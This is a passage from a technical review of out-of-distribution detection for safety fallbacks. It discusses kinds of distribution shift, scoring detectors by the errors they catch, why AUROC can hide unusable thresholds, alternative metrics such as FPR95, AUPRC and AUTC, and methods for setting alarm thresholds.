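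Accepting the altered input looks unwise for medical images. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) treated photographs of skin lesions with ink marks as OOD, because the marks make the classifier perform worse even though the lesions belong to known classes. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which resembles the lesions, than on black ink. Most of the 40 methods they tested did significantly worse when the marks looked unlike the lesions.

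One proposed explanation is that colour changes the features along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations in those directions. The distance doesn't take into account which ink misleads the classifier.

### How different is too different?

Drizzle changes an image less than a storm does, but no single raindrop turns an ID image into an OOD one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a non-heap into a heap. They measured the degree of shift instead of drawing a line between ID and OOD images.

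They used CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable features, and learned to split these features into a semantic half, for what the image shows, and a covariate half, for how it looks. For each of 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, they measured how far each half lay from its near neighbours in ImageNet-1K. They then sorted the images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, giving 64 groups, a few of which were too small to use.

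With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose by an average of 5.6 points per level of semantic shift, or about 39 points from the lowest level to the highest. The rise per level was 6.6 points for k-nearest neighbours but only 1.3 for GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. More covariate shift made new classes slightly harder to detect, lowering the AUROC of softmax confidence by about 2 points per level.

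Content mattered more than appearance here, which seems to contradict ImageNet-OOD. This is probably because ImageNet-21K consists mostly of the same kind of photographs as ImageNet-1K, so even its highest covariate level is mild. Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including watercolour and papercut, and many detectors had higher AUROCs as the style grew stranger. Style mattered slightly more than content for the Mahalanobis distance (2.9 points per level against 2.7), but barely mattered for softmax confidence (0.2 against 2.3). A mild change in appearance therefore seems to make a new class harder to detect, while a drastic change can be enough on its own for a detector to flag an image.

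The levels depend on CLIP's features, and a change that is small for CLIP may be large for the classifier in the machine. The idea still suits a control loop, because an engineer can record drizzle, rain and storms, measure the model's error rate in each, and choose where the fallback should take over without first deciding which of them is OOD.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

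Li and colleagues think better test images won't solve the problem. Feature distances indicate whether an input has unusual features, and uncertainty indicates whether the classifier can decide between known labels. These are different questions from whether the input came from another distribution.

For feature-based detectors, they separate two causes of failure. One is that the features may lack the information needed to tell ID from OOD images. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image and tested it on held-out examples. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector doesn't see the OOD images in advance. They count any ID/OOD confusion that remains as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

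Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that tells a cat from a dog, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The other cause is that useful information may be present but obscured by irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every feature direction, including many unrelated to the shift at hand. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose those directions, and using the 32 best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

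Both causes also appear outside image classification. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers the prediction of materials' properties, linear classifiers trained on both ID and OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 1.0 on some tasks where a distance detector stayed near 0.5 to 0.6. On other tasks, neither did much better than chance. Nonlinear classifiers gave almost the same results in these tests, which suggests that the linear ones missed little information that a more flexible classifier would find.

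Uncertainty scores work poorly on familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could be the right label, and uncertainty scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite problem occurred with the "striped" images in Textures. The classifier was as confident on these unusual images as on ordinary ones, and the detectors did no better than chance.

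A classifier trained with an "anything else" class can still miss outsiders that resemble a class it knows. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure also reduced a classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A monitor that makes a model less accurate in rain would be a poor choice for a machine that has to work in those conditions.

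Some of the measured failure is easier to fix than this suggests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this error raised one AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its findings as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since it found a similar gap between oracles and ordinary detectors.

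The more important limit is that the argument concerns detecting a different distribution rather than wrong answers. Li and colleagues took a language model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on pairs from another collection, SNLI. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pairs, uncertainty scores missed over 95% of the SNLI pairs. But both collections use the same three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so the model may well have answered many of the SNLI pairs correctly. If the alarm is meant to catch wrong answers, it was right to accept the pairs the model answered correctly. Likewise, high uncertainty about a photograph of several objects is weak evidence that the photograph is OOD, but quite possibly useful evidence that the classifier will pick the wrong label.

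### Scoring detectors by the errors they catch

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of preventing silent errors but test something else. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape from a species absent from its training data, an alarm would be pointless. If it mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, an alarm is needed, yet the usual OOD test counts accepting that bear as correct.

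The FD-Shifts benchmark covers ordinary test images, corruptions, unseen subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Its main metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The detector ranks the inputs from least to most unusual, and those below a cut-off are accepted. AURC is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over every possible cut-off, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong. If the detector rates that input the most unusual, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average about 0.06. If it rates the input the least unusual, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.52. AURC also depends on the classifier, since one that makes fewer errors gets a lower value.

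These are the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, multiplied by 1,000:

| Detector | Ordinary images | Unseen subtypes | Corruptions | New classes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 |
| Largest logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 |

Softmax confidence performed best on every type of shift except new classes, where the specialised detectors were somewhat better. The pattern was similar across the six training datasets, which included wildlife-camera pictures and tissue slides.

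Later work mostly agrees. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used the same protocol to compare 22 scores, and again found that simple probability scores were the best at catching errors on known classes. On new classes other scores did better, and which ones did best depended on the network and the size of the shift. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

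Yang and colleagues' table suggests why. The largest logit beats softmax confidence by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at detecting errors, even though every new-class image also counts as an error. When they looked at the rankings, they found that the two scores treated the new classes almost identically. The largest logit gained its advantage by rating the classifier's mistakes on known classes as more normal. This improves its result on a benchmark for new classes, but in a machine with a fallback, fewer of those mistakes would trigger the fallback.

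The baseline wins the comparison but still makes many mistakes. When the inputs include sketches, it scores 76.8% in the errors column, which means that in nearly a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it rated the wrong one as safer. The baseline is also easy to break by accident. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of a vision transformer's top probabilities to exactly 1, so the detector could not rank them. On CIFAR-10, computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for errors from 86% to 95%.

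Softmax confidence is also useful only when a model's outputs express confidence. *CURE-OOD* (2026) covers models that predict patients' survival from medical scans, where a large logit can mean high risk instead of high certainty. Scores designed for classifiers can then rank inputs in the wrong order, rating familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

### Which question suits a safety monitor

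If an alarm triggers a fallback, the detector should be judged on how well it flags the model's errors. This test needs labelled recordings from the machine's own surroundings, run through the exact model it will use. The labels should mark only errors too large for the controller to tolerate. Retraining the model changes which inputs it gets wrong, so the test has to be repeated even if the new model is more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Among versions at least as accurate as the original, average OOD detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose.

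An alarm for any change of distribution is more useful to the engineers than to the control loop. If a car has only driven in dry weather, a few correct answers in the rain don't establish its error rate there, and the engineers should know that it has left the tested conditions. They can be told without stopping the car for each rainy frame it handles correctly. New-class detection suits a team that collects unfamiliar objects for labelling. Full-spectrum testing makes sense for that team, because a foggy picture of a known object would waste the labellers' time.

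A system can't easily use one OOD score to decide how to respond to different kinds of unusual input. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors separated several kinds of OOD input from CIFAR-10 well, but the scores for those kinds overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which kind had occurred. A system that should log rain but brake for a deer needs another signal to tell them apart.

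In some applications, models do make more errors on unusual inputs. In *MOOD*, detectors had higher AUROCs in the settings where the model's error grew most. An engineer with labelled recordings can check whether this is true of a particular machine by comparing the model's error rates on flagged and unflagged inputs. If the two rates are about the same, the fallback is about as likely to interrupt a right answer as a wrong one, regardless of the detector's benchmark score.

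## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

A high AUROC does not imply a usable threshold, contrary to the third premise. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a machine runs with only one at a time. A detector could therefore score 0.99 and still be useless in a control loop, even on a benchmark that contained the right inputs, with each one labelled by whether it needed an alarm.

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. False-alarm rates up to 0.1% get a thousandth of the weight, while rates above 50% get half, even though a car that braked for half of all normal frames would be unusable.

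### Two detectors that both score 0.99

Detector A gives ID inputs scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its OOD scores follow the same curve shifted up by d. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so the probability that the OOD input scores higher is

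AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for in-distribution inputs and d for out-of-distribution inputs. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.99 requires d ≈ 3.29. If the detector flags every input that scores above a threshold t, its detection rate is Φ(d − t). A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires t ≈ 3.09, which gives a detection rate of Φ(0.20), or about 58%.

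Detector B scores 98% of OOD inputs above every ID input. The other 2% are all of one kind, and their scores have the same distribution as those of ID inputs. If each OOD input is paired with each ID input, B ranks 98% of the pairs correctly, plus half of the remaining 2% by chance, so its AUROC is also 0.99.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 98% |
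| 1% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 98% |
| One in a million | 7% | 98% |

With detector A, the engineer trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms. A works well if the machine can tolerate false alarms on 5% of its inputs, but it detects almost nothing if the rate must be one in a million. It misses the OOD inputs with the lowest scores, so checking an object again may help if its score rises as the machine gets closer.

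B works at any false-alarm budget, but changing its threshold does almost nothing to help it catch the 2% of OOD inputs it misses. To catch 99% of OOD inputs, B would have to flag half of all ID inputs, compared with 17% for A. Taking a second look doesn't help either. How dangerous this is depends on what the missed inputs are and how often they turn up in use. If inputs of this kind made up half of the OOD inputs in use, B's detection rate would drop to about 50% and its AUROC to 0.75. This weakness could be seen in advance only in results broken down by kind of input.

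The AUROC doesn't help in deciding whether to use detector B. B is probably the better choice for most machines, unless the kind of input it misses is the one that causes accidents.

### How little 0.99 guarantees

A third detector, C, performs worse than either when the false-alarm limit is strict. Suppose C scores 1% of ID inputs, perhaps frames with sun glare, above every OOD input and the other 99% below every OOD input. It detects no OOD inputs at any false-alarm rate below 1% and all of them at 1% or above. Its AUROC is also 0.99. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can therefore have any detection rate from 0% to about 99% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

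Something like C has appeared in research on membership inference attacks, which guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it found none of the training examples, and it did no better than guessing at any rate below 20%. The paper also describes an imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of the training examples with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUROC is barely above 50%, yet it seriously violates the privacy of the people in that 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that this region is visible.

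Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raises a more general objection. He grants that AUROC is objective and needs no input from the user, but warns that it can mislead when ROC curves cross, as those of A and B do at a false-alarm rate of about 12%. His deeper objection, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) set out again in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, is that comparing two detectors by AUROC means assuming different likely costs for each, although hitting a pedestrian is equally bad whichever detector is installed. For any given ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, each detector has a best threshold. Averaging over thresholds therefore amounts to averaging over cost ratios, and the weights in that average depend on the detector's own scores.

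Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming optimal thresholds. Suppose instead that a user takes a random test input and uses its score as the threshold. If the user is equally likely to care about any balance between the two errors, the expected loss is

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

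The loss at a randomly chosen threshold has the same meaning for every detector, so AUROC is coherent after all. But that loss is 0.25 for a perfect detector and 0.255 for one with an AUROC of 0.99, because the random threshold causes most of the loss in both cases. The reply justifies AUROC for users who can't choose a threshold well. An engineer designing a fallback has to choose one deliberately, so Hand's objection still matters for that engineer.

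### Other things missing from the score

AUROC also ignores how common OOD inputs are. It compares one OOD input with one ID input, so it is the same whether half of the inputs are OOD or one in a million. The share of alarms that are genuine does depend on how common OOD inputs are. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) points out that OOD inputs can make up more than half of a benchmark's test data, which is unrealistic for most deployed systems.

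An object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image, scores only the boxes it draws, so AUROC leaves out any unknown object the detector overlooks. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore questions whether AUROC and FPR95 are sufficient for safety-critical object detection, and adds measures that count overlooked objects as misses. AUROC also doesn't measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm.

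### The alternatives

The table applies the usual alternatives to A, B and C. All values are percentages.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| FPR95 as misses, accepting 95% of ID inputs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| FPR95 as false alarms, catching 95% of OOD inputs | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision-recall area, half of inputs OOD | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 OOD | 51 | 98 | 5 |
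| Partial AUROC, up to 10% false alarms | 92 | 98 | 90 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 1% false alarms | 73 | 98 | 0 |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 58 | 98 | 0 |

FPR95 describes a single operating point that a deployed system could use. But the 95% is a convention, and few systems would be usable with false alarms on 5% of their inputs. By the first version of FPR95, C is the best of the three detectors, although it catches nothing under a strict limit on false alarms. The second version has the further fault that its threshold depends on the OOD data, so a tester who uses five OOD datasets gets five thresholds for the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed system has to work with one threshold.

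The area under the precision-recall curve does account for how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, recall is the detection rate, and the area is the average precision over all detection rates. It separates A from B clearly when OOD inputs are rare. But on an ordinary benchmark, it reflects the mix of ID and OOD inputs that the tester happened to choose. It also depends on which class counts as positive, so papers often report two versions.

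Many papers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) whenever one class is rare, as *What Information Matters?* (2026) does for OOD detection. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation, and showed that it is wrong as a general rule. Swapping two neighbouring inputs that are ranked in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits tasks where false alarms do much more harm than misses. Where misses are the main danger, the mistakes that matter are among the low scores, which AUPRC weights least.

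Partial AUROC averages the detection rate over low false-alarm rates only. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020), which covers a contest to detect faulty machines by sound, sets the upper limit at 10%, on the grounds that people stop trusting a system that often raises false alerts. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) keeps that limit. A 10% limit is still loose, since A averages 92% over the range but detects only 58% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The score also depends on scaling. One common version rescales the area so that guessing scores 50%, which would turn A's 92% into 96%.

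The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate comes closest to what the designer of a fallback needs to know. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports it at 5% false alarms, but the result can change a great deal with the false-alarm rate chosen. In *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate* (Lugani, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), a baseline fault detector tested in a steelworks caught 58.0% of faulty sound samples at 1% false alarms and 7.5% at 0.1%. The measure's weakness is that it requires knowing what false-alarm rate is acceptable, and researchers introducing a general method usually can't know that.

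Franc and colleagues extend the idea to cover the classifier's mistakes. The tester sets the smallest share of ID inputs the system must accept and the largest share of OOD inputs it may let through. The result is either the classifier's error rate on the accepted ID inputs or a finding that the detector can't meet the limits. In their simulated example, the best possible score for separating ID from OOD had an AUROC of 0.88 and gave an error rate of 15.7%. Combining that score with an estimate of the classifier's risk of error cut the error rate to 13.3%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.88.

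### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that reflects how much harm a slightly misplaced threshold does. They simulated the scores of nine imaginary models in three groups, with near-identical AUROCs within each group. In the first group, every model separates ID from OOD perfectly. One model leaves a wide gap between the two sets of scores, so many thresholds would work. Another leaves almost no gap, so a small shift in the threshold would cause many errors. AUROC is 100% for both because it depends only on the order of the scores.

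Their Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR)/2

AUFPR is the area under the false-alarm curve, and AUFNR is the area under the miss curve. Lower is better: a perfect detector scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Of the nine models, one with an AUROC above 95% had the worst AUTC.

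The formula turns out to be simpler than it looks. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to its class's total. Averaged over all ID inputs, AUFPR is just the mean ID score. By the same reasoning AUFNR is one minus the mean OOD score, which gives

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)/2

Flach and colleagues had already noted that when thresholds are spread evenly over the score scale, the expected loss depends on the scores only through each class's mean. The means don't show how high the highest ID scores are, and those scores determine how many false alarms a strict threshold produces.

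The paper's experiment shows the consequence by comparing ODIN with SNGP, both trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from its training data. The values are percentages, and LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| OOD images | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | Misses at 5% false alarms, ODIN | Misses at 5% false alarms, SNGP |
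|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.4 | 33.6 | 26.4 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| LSUN | 97.9 | 99.1 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 40.4 | 18.3 | 50.9 | 5.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN but misses more than three times as many OOD images. SNGP's mean ID and OOD scores are further apart (0.03 and 0.50, against 0.45 and 0.78 for ODIN), but enough of its OOD scores are low that they overlap with its ID scores. On all three datasets, the detector with the better AUROC misses fewer OOD images.

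Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed each detector's miss rate most on the dataset where its AUTC was worst. That supports their idea, but each detector's AUROC was also worst on that dataset, so AUROC would have singled out the same datasets.

A bigger problem is that AUTC depends on how the scores are rescaled. Energy scores and Mahalanobis distances don't naturally run from 0 to 1, so a tester has to convert them. The ten inputs in the earlier AUROC example had ID scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and OOD scores of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Dividing these by 10 gives an AUTC of 0.27. Dividing by 100, as a tester might after seeing one extreme input, gives 0.48, which is nearly as bad as guessing. Moving the scores from 1 to 4 very close to 0 and those from 5 to 10 very close to 1, without changing their order, gives 0.10. All three versions have an AUROC of 0.96, and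 they flag the same inputs if the threshold is converted in the same way as the scores. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses this invariance to rescaling to show that scores with different formulas can be equivalent as detectors.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to scale and weights misses and false alarms equally, and they advise reporting a fixed operating point beside it. They are right to worry that a threshold that only just works on test data may fail in use. But the width of a gap means little without knowing how far the scores move when, say, the lens gets dirty. Plotting both error rates against the threshold is probably more useful than reporting the area, since an engineer can see what happens on either side of the intended setting.

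### The case for AUROC

A researcher with a new detection method usually doesn't know which machine it will run on, how serious a false alarm would be there or how often unusual inputs will occur. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this situation, because there is no reason to prefer correcting one ranking mistake over another when the consequences of errors are unknown. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) gives similar reasons for using AUROC and also reports a partial AUROC.

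Hand and Anagnostopoulos also allow an exception for screening, where people can examine only a fixed share of cases and don't yet know what that share will be. This exception applies to engineers who review the strangest recordings from a fleet of vehicles, but not to a control loop, which has to classify each input as it arrives.

Ranking detectors by AUROC often gives the same order as ranking them by false alarms at a fixed detection rate. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector has the higher AUROC and also detects more at every false-alarm rate. In the lunar lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at 95% detection for eight of the nine faults. On the hard faults, however, even the best detector's false-alarm rate at 95% detection was too high for it to be usable.

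The strongest practical argument for AUROC is that it is less noisy than a detection rate measured at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs for detector A. To measure the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, the tester has to set the threshold at the highest ID score. If the tester repeated the test with fresh inputs, nine results in ten would fall between about 28% and 71%, around a true value of 58%. AUROC compares every ID input with every OOD input, and nine estimates in ten would fall within about 0.003 of 0.99. Partial AUROC is a compromise between the two measures, and *LeakBoost* (2026) argues for it in privacy research partly because it is more stable than the detection rate at a single point.

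Even a stable estimate of AUROC doesn't distinguish A from C. The noise at strict false-alarm budgets comes mainly from having too few ID inputs, which are easy to collect because a machine produces them whenever it runs normally. With 100,000 of them and the same 1,000 OOD inputs, the range for A would narrow to about 55% to 61%. A company that already operates the machine usually has that many, but a laboratory comparing twenty methods on public photographs may not.

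## How the alarm threshold is chosen

The fourth premise is that a detector's error rates stay the same after deployment. Whether they do depends on how the engineer set the threshold and what data they used. At that stage, the engineer usually has few or no examples of the OOD inputs that will appear in deployment, so most methods set the threshold without such examples or use a substitute for them.

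### Accepting 95% of normal data

The usual method needs no OOD examples. The engineer runs the detector on held-out ID validation data and sets the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall below it. This fixes the false-alarm rate on the validation data at 5% but does not limit the miss rate. Papers that report FPR95 as a miss rate use this threshold.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, quote miss rates of 60% to 96% from the OpenOOD benchmark at this kind of threshold. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would miss 95% of the OOD ones, so the top of that range is no better than guessing. A fairly ordinary detector can miss this many. If its ID and OOD scores follow two bell curves of equal width, then at 5% false alarms it misses 57% of OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.85 and 76% with an AUROC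 of 0.75.

The convention also does not account for the costs of false alarms and misses for the particular machine, unlike a threshold derived from those costs.

### Tuning on known outliers

An engineer who has some OOD examples can choose the threshold that best separates them from ID data, but that threshold may suit only those examples. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) measured this risk with OD-test, a procedure that uses three datasets instead of two.

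Shafaei and colleagues first trained a model on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10. They then chose the detector's threshold, and any other settings, to separate held-out source images from one set of outliers. Finally, they tested the detector on new source images and a different set of outliers. Each test gave the two groups equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. They used seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs, along with two kinds of random noise, and ran every method on all 308 compatible triplets of datasets. For comparison, they ran the ordinary test, which uses the same kind of outliers for tuning and testing, on all 46 pairs.

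The simplest method was a network trained directly to distinguish source images from outliers. It was nearly perfect in the ordinary test, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. The source images came from the same distribution in both tests, so most of the drop was probably due to missed outliers. If the network accepted every source image, 68% accuracy would mean it caught only 36% of the new outliers.

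Methods with more adjustable parts generally lost more accuracy, because they had more freedom to fit the outliers used for tuning. Detectors with a single adjustable threshold had less freedom to do this, but they were still unreliable on larger and more varied images. ODIN did best on those images, with an average accuracy below 80%. The methods' averages ranged from about 60% to 78%. An autoencoder was nearly perfect when the source data was handwritten digits but did much worse on photographs. A density model did worse than guessing in some settings.

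A single cut-off is not always the best rule. Shafaei and colleagues noticed that the autoencoder's reconstruction error on outliers could be unusually low as well as unusually high. They got better results by flagging errors far from a typical value in either direction, although they then had to fit a second number during tuning.

The drop from near-perfect to 68% comes from changing the outliers. The networks in these experiments are old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but a more powerful network can fit the tuning outliers just as closely. Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the most varied outliers available and choosing a method that is unlikely to overfit them.

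### Reusing validation data

The in-distribution half of the tuning data can cause an even larger failure. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, studied language models that sort customers' messages by what the customer wants and should also recognise requests that fit none of their categories. Many researchers choose the threshold on the same validation data they used to tune the classifier.

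On a set of banking questions, a score based on similarity to known messages had a test AUROC of 93.5%, the second-highest of the four scores tested. But its F1 was 7.3% when the threshold was chosen on the same validation data used for tuning. F1 combines precision and recall, here averaged over all the categories, including "none of these". Khosla and Gangadharaiah then held out a third of the ID validation messages from tuning and chose the threshold on those. F1 rose to 80.0%, while AUROC was almost unchanged at 93.6%. Softmax confidence had an F1 of about 78% with either threshold.

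Tuning may have slightly overfitted the classifier to the validation messages, making them look more normal than new messages of the same kind. The similarity score is distorted more directly, because it compares each message with the nearest validation message, and each validation message matches itself perfectly. A threshold chosen on those scores will flag most new messages, however ordinary they are. This mistake is easy to avoid, but readers cannot detect it if a paper reports only AUROC.

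### Mistakes as stand-ins for outliers

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to set the threshold without OOD examples, which is to choose the value that best separates ID inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right. They tested this with softmax confidence and with a network that has a second output for its confidence. Training mixes the right answer into this network's prediction when its confidence is low, but also penalizes low confidence. The network therefore does best by giving low confidence only to inputs it would otherwise get wrong.

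The table gives their results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with other photographs as OOD inputs. Each figure is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, in percent.

| Network | Softmax, tuned on OOD images | Softmax, tuned on mistakes | Learned confidence, tuned on OOD images | Learned confidence, tuned on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
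| WideResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

The substitute lost at most 1.8 points. In every test, the threshold chosen on mistakes was also more cautious, so it flagged more inputs of both kinds. That suits a fallback meant to catch errors, since the engineer is tuning the threshold on the errors the alarm should detect.

The evidence is limited to one ID dataset and OOD images that were fairly easy to detect. The method also needs misclassified validation images. These networks mislabelled between 3% and 6% of test images, so 1,000 validation images would yield only 30 to 60 mistakes, and a more accurate network would yield fewer. The detector will still miss any OOD input that scores as normal as a correctly classified image.

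### One threshold for each class

A false-alarm rate of 5% over all ID inputs can hide large differences between classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared a single threshold with a separate one for each class the classifier can predict. An image classified as a truck then has to pass the threshold for trucks. Both versions aimed at 5% false alarms. These are the results for a detector based on the largest logit, in percent:

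| Classifier trained on | False alarms by class, one threshold | False alarms by class, separate thresholds | Misses, one threshold | Misses, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 to 8.8 | 5.0 to 5.1 | 39 | 42 |
| German traffic signs | 0 to 24.1 | 5.0 to 6.7 | 33 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 to 16.2 | 5.0 to 6.1 | 73 | 71 |
| ImageNet | 0 to 27.1 | 5.1 to 10.0 | 57 | 65 |

With a single threshold for all classes, the ImageNet detector flagged more than a quarter of the normal images in its worst class and none in its best. Other detectors did worse on traffic signs. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged 67.5% of the normal images in one sign class, and a detector that draws a boundary around the normal data flagged 99.2% of them.

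Separate thresholds even out the false alarms, but they can increase misses. Guarrera and colleagues consider the increase slight and acceptable, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where misses rose by three points, but less so for ImageNet, where they rose by eight.

The rates in the table are also somewhat more even than they would be on new images. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across the ten classes was only 0.03 points. With 1,000 new images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the rates were almost certainly measured on the same images used to set the thresholds. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that a class with very few examples doesn't provide enough data to set a meaningful threshold.

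### Adjusting the threshold with human labels

If no OOD examples are available before deployment, a system can collect them while in use. Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a method that does this with a person's help and limits how many OOD inputs the detector misses. Their example is a brain-scan classifier that passes unfamiliar scans to a doctor.

The threshold starts so low that the system flags everything, and a person labels every input as ID or OOD. The system uses the OOD labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then moves to the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays below the limit, for instance 5%. From then on, the person labels all flagged inputs and a small random share p of the accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts as 1/p inputs to account for those that nobody checked.

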